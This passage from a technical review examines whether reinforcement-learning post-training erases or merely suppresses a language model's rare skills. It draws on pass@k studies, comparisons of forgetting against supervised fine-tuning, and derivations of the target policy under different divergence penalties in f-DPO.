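A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts will solve it at least once in about 92 per cent of sets of 256 attempts. If training cuts that rate to 0.01 per cent, only 2.5 per cent of sets will contain a correct answer. The loss of a rare skill can therefore show up in pass@256 while barely changing pass@1.

Pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls. On a hypothetical test of 100 problems, a model before RL solves each of 60 easier problems in 30 per cent of attempts, each of 30 harder ones in 1 per cent, and the last 10 never. After RL, it solves each of the easier problems in 70 per cent of attempts and each of the harder ones in 0.01 per cent. Pass@1 rises from 18 to 42 per cent, and pass@256 falls from 88 to 61 per cent.

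Measuring pass@k means judging hundreds of answers to every problem, so most of this evidence comes from RLVR, where a program can check them. Some of it should carry over to RLHF. A learned reward can't reinforce a behaviour that never appears in the samples either, and where a run includes a reverse-KL penalty, the penalty for dropping the behaviour is just as small. The size of the losses may differ, though. RLHF could lose more, because a reward model may score an unusual correct answer below a conventional one. But many RLVR runs have no KL penalty and some last thousands of steps, so they may drift further than a typical RLHF run.

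### Base models overtake at large k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared RL-trained models with their base models by counting the problems each solved at least once in k attempts. For mathematics, it tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B on six sets of problems. The RL-trained models solved more at k = 1, but the base models caught up once k reached the tens or hundreds, and then passed them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its RL-trained version at k = 128. Two RL-trained models known for high scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, led their base models there by nearly 30 per cent at k = 1 but fell behind at larger k. The same pattern appeared in programming and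 in mathematics with diagrams.

Over the course of one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 steadily declined.

RL puts at risk the problems that the base model solved only occasionally. After RL, Qwen2.5-7B had fewer Minerva problems that it solved in 10 or 20 per cent of attempts, more that it solved nearly every time, and more that it never solved. One would expect this if training reinforces only the successes it happens to sample.

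Some of the base models' advantage could be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right one at least once. A base model whose answers are more scattered gets more lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on AIME problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. The base model had a valid solution for five of six such problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the RL model had one for four of six. The sample is small, but the programming results support the finding, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident.

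A bigger worry is that the sampling settings can make a decline look like a complete loss. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, as did Karouzos and colleagues. Suppose a rare method begins with one of two possible next tokens, and the model picks that token 20 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.6, it picks the token 9 per cent of the time. If training halves the original probability to 10 per cent, the lower temperature reduces it to 2.5 per cent, and top-p then removes it. The method's measured frequency falls from 9 per cent to zero, although the model would still begin it in one of every ten attempts at a temperature of 1. With two possible tokens, these settings remove any token whose probability at a temperature of 1 is below about 15 per cent. This may be why RL models fail to solve some of the problems at k = 256.

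### The part played by the KL penalty

Reverse KL did not cause the crossover in general, because Yue and colleagues removed the KL term from their own training runs, as the developers of the two strong AIME models had done. The losses in those runs show the effect of the reward and the sampling without a KL term to keep the policy near its reference.

In one test, adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This drop doesn't follow from the target formula, since so weak a penalty hardly affects the balance between right and wrong answers and favours the reference model's own proportions among the right ones. The result resembles Kirk and colleagues' finding that a stronger penalty made summaries less varied, and is no better explained. It is also a single comparison with a very weak penalty, and if the training code used GRPO's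 usual k3 estimator in the loss, the gradient was closer to forward KL anyway.

Six RL algorithms gave similar coverage, and raising the number of samples per problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly without closing the gap. But a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every k. Post-training doesn't have to narrow what a model can solve if the data contain solutions the model lacked.

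### Counting the problems gained and lost

Averages can hide gains and losses that cancel out. Three studies from 2026 compared which individual problems a model solved before and after RL. Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* compares each of 20 publicly released RL models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to the reasoning model it started from. Zhai, Shao and colleagues, in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a small set of documents. Verma, in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested one RL-trained version of Qwen3-14B on mathematics.

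| Test | Problems | Attempts at each | Solved only after RL | Solved only before RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, 18 of the released models | 5,400 in total | 8 | 392 | 457 |
| Search agent, mathematics without searching | 100 | 64 | 3 | 3 |
| Search agent, two separate searches | 100 | 64 | 5 | 1 |
| Search agent, second search depends on the first | 100 | 64 | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 30 | 64 | 0 | 1 |

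Chance alone produces many of these differences. If two identical models each solve a problem in 10 per cent of attempts, and each gets eight attempts, there is a 49 per cent chance that only one of them solves it.

Verma's result is the weakest of the three. Pass@64 fell from 0.667 before RL to 0.633 after, or from 20 of 30 problems solved to 19. A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts has a 47 per cent chance of solving it in 64, so evaluating the same model twice could easily produce the same change. Verma acknowledges that 30 problems can't give a precise estimate, but still calls the result decisive for this training setup and used it to cancel a longer run. Cancelling may have been sensible given the cost, but a difference of one problem is not evidence that RL reduced what the model could solve. The comparison also includes only one trained checkpoint, so it can't show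 what a KL penalty would have changed.

### What the released models gained

Yang splits the rise in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing is the gain from completing more answers before the token limit. Reliability is the gain from completed answers being right more often. Reach is the RL model's score on problems where the starting model completed all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems that the RL model got wrong eight times.

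Four of the 20 models started from a model that often ran out of tokens at the length used in training. In physics, finishing added 7.8 percentage points to these four models' average score, and reliability added 0.2. For the other 16, finishing added 0.2 points and reliability added 3.2. Reach averaged 0.3 points across all 20 models and did not exceed 2.1 points for any model on any of the four physics and mathematics tests.

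Reach subtracts losses from gains, so models can lose some problems and still have a reach near zero. The table shows more problems solved only by the starting model than only by the RL model. But in about two thirds of these cases, the model that failed had left at least one answer unfinished. If both groups include only problems where the failing model finished every attempt, 128 remain for the RL models and 153 for the starting models. That difference is less than 0.5% of the 5,400 comparisons, which are not independent because they reuse the same 300 problems and several models share a starting point.

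Many of the apparent gaps disappeared with more samples. Yang gave the starting models 56 more attempts at each of 121 problems that only an RL model had solved, and they solved 87. Most of the other 34 gaps either disappeared when Yang generated new answers or reflected only a difference in the form of the answer, while three were real gains in physics. The same thing happens in the other direction. With 24 more attempts, RL models solved 23 per cent of the problems that the starting models had got wrong eight times, and the starting models solved 27 per cent of those that the RL models had got wrong. The starting models therefore have slightly better coverage, as Yue and colleagues also found, but the difference is much smaller than the one Yue and colleagues reported on Minerva.

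Eight attempts are too few to reveal much about rare skills. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time will fail all eight attempts 92 per cent of the time, so the count missed most skills at that level, and their loss as well. The main physics test also left out problems that another reasoning model never solved, which limits what it could show about how hard a problem the models could solve. Yang's results are good evidence about where the ordinary gains of RL come from, but weaker evidence that rare skills survived.

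The study also allows a rough comparison, since eight of its 20 models were trained with some form of KL penalty and at least 11 without one. All eight had at most 4 billion parameters, and every model of that size had a reach in physics between −0.7 and +0.7 points, with or without a penalty. If the penalty protected coverage, the effect was too small to show up in eight models. The training runs also differed in data, length and algorithm, which could hide a modest effect.

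### A search agent that seemed to gain

Zhai and colleagues conclude, more optimistically, that RL enlarged the set of problems their agent can solve. Their hardest questions need two searches, the second of which depends on the first. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent must first find out who the director is. On 100 such questions, the RL agent solved 81 in at least one of 64 attempts, and its starting model solved 77. The gap grew with the number of attempts, whereas in Yue and colleagues' tests the base models overtook the RL-trained models.

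The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. The two models differed on only six questions, five in RL's favour and one against. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 22 per cent of the time. The models also differed on six of the mathematics questions, which the training did not cover, so noise alone could produce this many changes. The agent's lead also depends on when training stopped. A copy saved 150 steps earlier solved 78 questions, only one more than the starting model.

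Failing 64 times doesn't establish the still stronger claim that the starting model couldn't solve these questions with any number of attempts, because it is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4.6 per cent. The paper's explanation also fits a change in how often the model succeeds better than it fits a new ability. On all five questions that only the RL agent solved, the starting model's first search found the right document, but the model then made mistakes in using it. Zhai and colleagues describe RL as shifting probability among strategies that the model already had.

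This agent is also an unusual case for studying what models lose in RL, because RL did not make it more reliable on the hardest questions. Its single-attempt success rate on them fell from 36.3 to 33.5 per cent. A policy that hasn't concentrated its probability on common answers is unlikely to lose rare ones, and the agent used slightly more distinct search sequences per question after RL, 45.5 on average against 40.1 before. Its training included a KL penalty, but with GRPO and the k3 estimator, so the run provides little evidence about what reverse KL preserves.

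The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is firmer. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on expert answers to the same 200 training questions. On the hardest test questions, the fine-tuned model lost seven that the starting model could solve and gained three, and its distinct search sequences fell to 14.7 per question. Of the ten questions that only the RL agent or only the fine-tuned model could solve, the RL agent solved nine. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. As in Olmo 3, imitating a narrow set of examples reduced the model's range more than RL did.

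### Erased or rarely sampled

These counts don't show whether a missing skill is gone from the model. To use a rare method successfully, a model has to start it and complete it correctly. Suppose the base model starts a method in 2 per cent of attempts and finishes half of those correctly, for a success rate of 1 per cent. Training could cut that rate to 0.01 per cent by making the model start the method only once in 5,000 attempts, or by leaving the start rate unchanged but damaging the execution so that only one start in 200 succeeds. Pass@256 is 2.5 per cent either way. But if a developer supplies the opening lines of the method, the first model finishes correctly half the time and the second almost never does. It is reasonable to call the skill suppressed in the first model and largely erased in the second.

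The best evidence for suppression comes from prompting. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al.) prompts a model for several answers with a probability for each, instead of just one answer. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did. In a model whose diversity had fallen at successive stages of post-training, it brought diversity back to about two thirds of the base model's level. The weights stayed the same, so the model must have kept the ability to write text at least that varied.

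This is strong evidence about variety but weaker evidence about rare skills. A diversity score can recover even if the model's new stories differ from those it lost. When the model lists several answers in one response, it can also avoid repeating itself, which it can't do across independent samples. Writing five jokes needs no competence that training might have damaged, whereas an unusual proof has to be correct. Testing whether skills recover would require a way to check answers and a list of problems the trained model had stopped solving. Prompting can also fail to bring back an alternative, as the loss of steerability in Dierking and colleagues' models showed.

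Yue and colleagues instead raised the RL model's temperature until its outputs were as unpredictable, token by token, as the base model's at 0.6. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so a general loss of randomness explains only part of the gap. The rest of the gap doesn't mean that skills were erased, because a higher temperature makes every unlikely token more likely, including errors. If it adds a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake at each of 300 tokens, only about 5 per cent of answers will avoid one, and any rare method that the model starts will usually fail before the end.

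Comparisons of the models' reasoning also point towards suppression, at least for skills that are only moderately rare. Yang had language models compare right and wrong physics solutions, name the step that made the difference, and look for that step in the other model's attempts. On problems that both models sometimes solved, the search found all 19 decisive steps from the starting models' solutions in the RL models' attempts. On problems that only one of the two had solved, a human reader confirmed ten steps that appeared in a starting model's solution but not in the RL solution beside it. Six turned up in the RL model's other attempts and four did not. In the opposite direction, nine of 11 steps from RL solutions turned up in the starting model's other attempts. The search covered only four other attempts per problem, so the four missing steps may be rare, but they are the closest thing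 in these studies to a specific piece of reasoning that a model lost.

A measurement by Verma suggests how suppression could happen. The base Qwen3-14B continued 32 mathematics prompts for 64 tokens each, and Verma compared the probability of every token before and after RL. The 5 per cent of tokens where the base model had been least certain accounted for half of the total change, and the more uncertain half of tokens accounted for 99.8 per cent. Training seems to have changed the model's choices where it was uncertain and left the other tokens almost unchanged. If so, the model could still be able to carry out a method it no longer chooses. The measurement can't confirm this, because the continuations always followed the base model's most likely token. They contain no rare methods, so they can't show whether the RL model would still complete one. Part of the pattern is also automatic, since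 a token that already has a probability near 100 per cent has little room to rise.

Verma found the largest loss in a skill that was not rare. The checkpoint that lost one problem in 30 was also tested on AIME in thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Its average score fell from 45.8 to 22.2 per cent, far more than the variation between repeated runs. A version trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the originals fixed, scored 46.7 per cent, although it had trained for 100 steps instead of 200. A pass@k test on the kind of problem used in training did not reveal the drop. We also can't tell from the lower score whether the ability was erased. The evaluation had a fixed token limit, so the model may have been reasoning worse or running out of tokens more often, which Yang found can change scores considerably.

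Quick relearning would be good evidence that a skill had only been suppressed, but none of these studies tested for it on problems that a model had lost the ability to solve. Yang came closest by training an 8-billion-parameter model repeatedly on 60 hard physics problems. Its success rate on them rose from 10 to 28 per cent, with no improvement on 293 other hard problems or on a separate test. This shows that reward can strengthen a skill that still appears occasionally, but it was not recovery, because those problems had never been easy for the model. Olmo 3's Instruct line regained some of the diversity that its Think model had lost, but this took 2.2 million new examples, which could equally have taught new variety or revived the old.

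To test directly whether a skill is gone, a developer would start with problems that the base model solves at a known low rate, measured over thousands of attempts, and that the RL model no longer solves in as many. The developer would check whether the RL model can finish solutions when given their opening lines, then briefly train it on a few successful base-model solutions and give the same training to a control model that never had the skill. If the RL model learned much faster than the control, the skill had survived in some form. A user who asks a question once will almost never see a method that appears once in 10,000 attempts, whether the skill was suppressed or erased. But the developer may be able to recover a suppressed skill with just a different prompt or a little training, while an erased one has to be taught again from examples, which may no longer exist if nobody kept the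 base model.

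## Can reinforcement learning protect old skills?

Several studies have found that RL damages a model's existing skills much less than supervised fine-tuning does. They measure forgetting, a fall in accuracy on tasks outside the new training data. For example, a model trained on chemistry questions might become worse at writing code. Some researchers attribute RL's advantage to mode-seeking, the same property that others blame for lost variety.

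In an extreme case described by Lambert, Chu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to navigate city streets using absolute directions such as north and east, then tested it with left and right. Before this training, the model got 80.8 per cent of steps right on the test. RL raised the figure to 91.8 per cent, and supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3 per cent. Lambert concludes that fine-tuning destroyed the model's spatial reasoning. However, a model that still reasoned well would score just as badly if it always answered in compass directions.

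### The argument from mode-seeking

Lambert notes that supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL from its training data to the model, while RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL from the model to the target distribution π*. Forward KL is mass-covering, but Lambert argues that expecting supervised fine-tuning to preserve more of the model's existing abilities for this reason assumes a policy with only one mode.

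Suppose the policy has an old mode, which represents its prior knowledge, and a new mode near the task it has to learn. Supervised fine-tuning makes the new examples probable by stretching the policy to cover them, which takes probability from the old mode. RL trains on the policy's own responses and can move the new mode towards higher reward while leaving the old one in place.

This picture comes from *Retaining by Doing*, in which Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) simulated it with Gaussians. They measured the policy's overlap with each peak on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared forward and reverse KL once overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9. With a single-Gaussian policy, overlap with the old peak fell by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, consistent with the usual intuition. With a mixture of two Gaussians, it fell by 0.12 under forward KL and hardly changed under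 reverse KL.

The result depends on which distribution the forward KL averages over. Chen and colleagues drew the training data only from the new peak, so a policy that splits its probability equally between the peaks has a forward KL of about 0.69 nats and can reach zero only by abandoning the old peak. If half of the data came from the old peak, the same policy would already be at zero, and abandoning the old peak would make the divergence very large. RL's target, π*, includes the old behaviours because it is a reweighted copy of the reference policy. The simulation is therefore weak evidence against a forward-KL penalty towards the reference policy, which would average over those behaviours too.

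Developers can also put old behaviours into the fine-tuning data. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the latest model answer a small set of old prompts, keeps the answers that score well, and adds them to the training examples. The loss is still forward KL, but the data now cover some of what the model might forget. Replaying the model's low-scoring answers worked worse than a plain replay baseline, so using the model's own outputs isn't enough.

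Another problem with the Gaussian picture is that it puts old and new knowledge in a single distribution, where they compete for probability. A language model has a separate distribution for each prompt, so making a chemistry answer more likely doesn't directly make any answer to a coding question less likely. Forgetting across tasks happens because the tasks share parameters. Two methods of answering the same prompt do compete for probability, but in that case RL can also make the old method rarer.

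### How much each method forgot

Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: general knowledge (MMLU), following explicit instructions (IFEval) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). They tested each model on the other two tasks, on mathematics and on two sets of safety prompts. For supervised fine-tuning, they kept only the correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

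Supervised fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter Llama on MMLU raised its MMLU score by 11.1 percentage points but lowered its average on the other tests by 38.5. RL raised its MMLU score by 14.6 points and its other scores slightly. The two methods differed less on the other tests when the 7-billion-parameter Qwen learned to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning gained 24.2 points on that task and lost 5.6 elsewhere, while RL gained 17.0 and lost 0.2.

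Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same pattern with a fairer comparison. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping old skills. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned mathematics, chemistry or tool use, and a robot-control model learned to pick up a can. RL improved performance on the new task while scores on older tasks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning lowered those scores, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

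In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then trained these copies on mathematics problems, using RL or supervised fine-tuning, and tested the results on six general benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points, whether the data contained one worked solution per problem or about 23. RL left the average about unchanged.

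### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far training moves the model on the new task. They argue that, of the many policies that usually solve a task, RL tends to find one close to the starting model, while supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards whatever distribution produced its examples.

They tested this on a small image classifier that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The forward KL from the starting model, measured only on digits, explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, which is the only one of these results that Lambert quotes. Reverse KL explained 93 per cent, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one direction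 over the other. For language models, forward KL explained 71 per cent.

The best evidence for the explanation comes from an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues. They worked out which correct labels for the digits were closest to the starting model's predictions. A classifier trained on those labels with supervised fine-tuning forgot less than one trained by RL. Training on the outputs of an RL model gave about the same trade-off as RL itself. On this account, how much a model forgets depends on the distribution it learns, and supervised data can provide one that limits forgetting.

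*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) presents this account and the mode-seeking one as complementary. But Chen and colleagues report that the link between KL and forgetting didn't always hold in their experiments. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on correct answers that the starting model had written, and the models still forgot a great deal. According to a lemma in *RL's Razor*, keeping only a model's correct answers gives the distribution closest to that model among all distributions that are always correct. If a close target were enough to prevent forgetting, the fine-tuned models should have forgotten very little.

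Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct policy closest to the starting policy. If the model is flexible enough, this is the starting policy with its wrong answers removed. Every correct method keeps its share relative to the others, so rare skills that produce correct answers would be preserved.

However, the proof assumes that each update completely refits the model to the filtered answers, which ordinary gradient steps don't do. In the earlier example of plain gradient updates, the probability of a rare correct answer fell from 1 per cent to about 0.012 per cent as a common one came to dominate.

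The KL divergence from the starting model hardly reflects the loss of the rare answer. The policy that has almost lost it is 2.22 nats from the starting model in reverse KL and 3.81 in forward KL. A policy with the same accuracy that kept the two correct answers in their original proportions is 2.13 nats away in reverse KL and 3.75 in forward KL. Nearly all of the divergence comes from removing wrong answers, so a KL measurement that predicts forgetting on other tasks may not reveal the loss of a rare answer on this one.

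### Sampling, penalty or learning rate

The reverse KL penalty in the RLHF objective can't explain most of these results. Shenfeld and colleagues trained without one. Chen and colleagues compared β = 0.05 with β = 0 and found similar trade-offs, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. Lambert's derivation divides by β, so it doesn't apply to a run without a penalty.

Both teams instead credit on-policy sampling, which means training on responses that the current model has just produced. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four algorithms on chemistry questions, varying whether the responses came from the model and whether training made wrong ones less likely. The two on-policy algorithms caused less forgetting, whether or not they penalized wrong answers. Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting if the model wrote new answers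 at the start of each pass through the data.

A more recent challenge concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Chen and colleagues had tried a lower one when fine-tuning models on their own answers, which reduced forgetting but left the models worse at the new task. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons and also lowered the batch size, the number of examples per update. The table shows the change in points on the new task, followed by the average change on the other tasks.

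| Model and new task | Fine-tuning, higher rate | Fine-tuning, lower rate | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

Most of the forgetting in the original comparisons therefore came from the choice of settings. RL still kept more of its old skills in both 1-billion-parameter comparisons, and Joshi and colleagues didn't adjust its settings as they had for fine-tuning, so RL may well have a small advantage. Their objection applies less to *RL's Razor*, which compared many settings of each method. It could apply to Bansal and colleagues, who trained every run to convergence and might have seen less forgetting with a lower learning rate.

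Each of these comparisons changes several things at once, because RL and supervised fine-tuning differ in their data, loss and source of feedback. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, separated some of these factors by training a small model to imitate a larger one. They varied which model wrote the responses and which direction of KL between the two models the loss used. At the lower of two learning rates, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, they fell by 11 to 14 points. Neither the choice of model to write the responses nor the direction of KL made much difference.

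The direction of the KL did affect variety. When the small model wrote the responses, both directions gave similar pass@1 on the arithmetic puzzles it had trained on, but forward KL gave clearly higher pass@10. This is expected if forward KL is mass-covering, and it happened without a matching difference in forgetting. Separately, models trained on-policy did better on a harder version of the puzzles. These experiments had no reward, and the small models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so we can't tell from them how large either effect would be in RLHF.

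Joshi and colleagues tested self-distillation, another method that separates sampling from mode-seeking. The model writes an answer and learns to match the probabilities of a slowly updated copy of itself that has seen a correct demonstration. The sampling is on-policy, but the loss at each token is forward KL. On tool use, self-distillation gained 26 points and lost only 0.6 on older tasks, while fine-tuning at a suitable learning rate gained 25 and lost 1.4. Keeping old skills evidently doesn't require a mode-seeking loss. The methods differed more on bar-exam questions, where self-distillation learned more and lost 5.4 points elsewhere, compared with 9.9 for fine-tuning. It is therefore unclear how much on-policy sampling helps once developers have tuned the learning rate.

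### Skills that are seldom needed and answers that are rare

Forgetting experiments measure skills that a model may seldom need but performs reliably when asked, such as the Welsh answers mentioned earlier. They show that a model trained by RL on chemistry can usually still do the other tasks tested, but not whether it can still find an unusual solution that it used to produce in one of every hundred attempts at a chemistry problem.

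On-policy sampling can protect skills on other tasks because the model learns from answers it already tends to give, so training can improve it without large changes that affect those tasks. But on the training prompts, the rare answers that sampling misses still lose probability to the common ones.

Like pass@1, average benchmark scores barely reflect that loss. In some of their tests, Joshi and colleagues had the model choose the most probable token at every step, so the scores didn't measure less likely outputs. Even large losses can be hard to see in some averages. At the highest learning rate, scores on tests that required written answers fell by 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests.

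Bansal and colleagues measured both kinds of loss and found that fine-tuning and RL each did better on one. Fine-tuning on about 23 solutions per problem gave higher pass@8 and pass@32 than RL on GSM8K but lowered scores on the general benchmarks, which RL preserved. They also averaged RL and fine-tuning updates at every step, using one solution per problem. This preserved the general benchmark scores and gave higher pass@32 than either method alone with the same data, though pass@1 was lower.

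Bansal and colleagues found that RL applied directly to a pre-training checkpoint raised pass@32 as well as pass@1. RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 per cent in a model pre-trained on only 4 billion tokens. This improvement in both measures is the hardest result to reconcile with the pass@k losses in the previous section. When the researchers fine-tuned the model first, RL still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that RL narrows a model's range only when it follows supervised fine-tuning.

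The starting point probably explains part of the difference, because a model that solves 2 per cent of problems at the first attempt can gain many more than it can lose. The prompts for the starting checkpoints also included eight worked examples, while RL rewarded the trained models for using the right format without any, so some of the improvement may reflect better formatting. Bansal and colleagues also left out runs on early checkpoints in which RL failed to improve the model, so their figures describe what RL can do when it works.

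This still conflicts with the results of Yue and colleagues, who found losses at large k after applying RL to base models. The Qwen 2.5 models used in many such experiments may have seen similar problems during pre-training, a form of contamination that Lambert considers a serious complication for early RLVR research. If they had also seen the solutions, RL on those models would resemble RL after fine-tuning, and the two findings would be consistent. To test this, researchers would need to apply RL to strong base models whose training data are known and sample hundreds of answers to each problem. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 answers, where a method with a success rate of 0.1 per cent has only about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

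## What do other divergences change in preference optimization?

Using a divergence other than reverse KL in DPO requires replacing the logarithm of π/π_ref in the loss. Wang and colleagues derived the replacement for other f-divergences to obtain f-DPO. Their derivation also gives the policy that perfect training would produce under each divergence, which shows how much of a rare behaviour each would keep.

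### From the penalty to the loss

f-DPO starts from the RLHF objective with a general f-divergence as the penalty. For each prompt, the policy should maximise

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β · Σ π_ref(y)·f(π(y)/π_ref(y))

while its probabilities add up to 1 and none of them is negative. The standard method gives each constraint a multiplier. The sum has one multiplier, λ, and each response has its own, a(y), for the rule against negative probabilities. At the optimum, no small change in any probability improves the objective, which means that

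r(y) = β·f′(u) + λ − a(y)

where u is π/π_ref, as before.

As in DPO, the constant λ cancels because it is the same for every response to a prompt. The a(y) terms can differ between responses, so they would not cancel. But at the optimum, a(y)·π(y) = 0, so a(y) can be non-zero only for a response with a probability of exactly zero. No such response exists if f′ is undefined at zero. For the divergences in f-DPO, f′(u) falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero, so raising a missing response's probability above zero would initially reduce the penalty at an infinite rate. The optimal policy therefore gives non-zero probability to every response that the reference can produce, and a(y) is always zero.

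With r = β·f′(u) + λ, the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss

−log σ(β·f′(u_w) − β·f′(u_l))

Here u_w is for the preferred response, u_l is for the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. Under reverse KL, f′(u) is log u + 1, the ones cancel in the subtraction, and the loss is the same as DPO's. For the other divergences, f′(u) is log(2u/(1 + u)) for Jensen–Shannon, −1/u for forward KL, and (1 − u^(−α))/α for an α-divergence.

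Wang and colleagues first wrote the general solution with the normalising constant as Z(x), the number that DPO's formula divides by. This would leave Z inside f′, where it is harder to remove, and the developer would have to estimate it for every prompt. Writing the constant as λ avoids this problem. It is also more accurate, because subtracting a constant from every reward has the same effect as dividing every probability by a constant only under reverse KL.

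Chi-squared fails the condition because its f′ is −2 at zero, so a response with a low enough reward gets zero probability. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, fails because its f′ takes only two values.

### What survives when training is perfect

Solving r = β·f′(u) + λ for the policy gives the target distribution under each divergence. For forward KL, it is β·π_ref/(λ − r), where λ is larger than the highest reward. For an α-divergence, u is [1 + α(λ − r)/β]^(−1/α). For Jensen–Shannon, u is v/(2 − v), where v = exp((r − λ)/β). The table applies these formulas with β = 0.1 to a behaviour that starts at 1 per cent probability and has a lower reward than all other responses.

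| Reward gap | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | α-divergence (α = 0.5) | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37% | 0.23% | 0.45% | 0.50% |
| 0.2 | 0.14% | 0.07% | 0.25% | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | 0.007% | 0.003% | 0.08% | 0.17% |
| 1 | 5 in 10 million | 2 in 10 million | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| 2 | 2 in 100 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 0.008% | 0.05% |

With a gap of 1, the behaviour would have about a 60 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a thousand attempts under forward KL, and about a one in 2,200 chance under reverse KL.

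The difference comes from how fast the share falls as the gap widens. Under reverse KL the decline is exponential, so every further 0.23 of reward cuts the share tenfold. Under Jensen–Shannon the share falls at the same rate, because f′ is close to log(2u) when u is small, but the factor of 2 halves the behaviour's probability. Under forward KL the decline follows a power law, and once the gap is large compared with β, doubling the gap only halves the share. With α = 0.5, doubling the gap cuts the share to about a quarter.

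### Equal β is not equal strength

These figures overstate the advantage of forward KL, because the forward-KL policy also follows the reward less closely. Reverse KL with β raised to 0.42 would give exactly the same policy, with 0.09 per cent left at a gap of 1.

The same is true whenever a prompt has only two levels of reward. In these formulas, u depends only on a response's reward, so it takes just two values, and the average reward fixes both because the probabilities must add up to 1. Two penalties that reach the same average reward on a prompt therefore have the same optimal policy, whichever strictly convex f they use. In RLVR, where an answer is either right or wrong, changing the divergence changes the target for a given prompt only as changing β would. The choice of divergence can still affect how training approaches the target, and how strongly a single β affects easy prompts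 relative to hard ones.

With more than two reward levels, the choice of divergence changes how probability is spread across them. Suppose half of the reference model's answers earn a reward of 1 and half earn 0, and the developer sets β separately for each divergence so that the better half's total probability rises to 95 per cent. This takes a β of 0.34 for reverse KL, 0.51 for Jensen–Shannon, 0.11 for forward KL and 0.28 for chi-squared. The next table shows what happens to a rare behaviour that starts at 1 per cent, ignoring its small effect on the totals.

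| Reward of the rare behaviour | Chi-squared | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.44% | 0.32% | 0.19% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| −1 | 0 | 0.005% | 0.013% | 0.05% |

Among policies with equal reward, the one trained with forward KL keeps the least of a behaviour that scores slightly below the best answers and the most of one that scores far below everything else. This is because the share it keeps depends on 1/(λ − r), which changes steeply near the top of the reward scale and hardly at all near the bottom. A rare skill that the reward model slightly underrates would therefore survive better under reverse KL, and better still under chi-squared. Forward KL would help preserve a skill that the reward model badly underrates, but it would equally preserve bad behaviour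 that deserves its low score.

This is one example with ideal optimisation, and real rewards take many values. Still, it shows that a comparison at a single β can't separate the effect of the divergence from the effect of the penalty's strength. A fair test would train each divergence at several values of β and compare runs that reach the same reward.

### The test on Pythia

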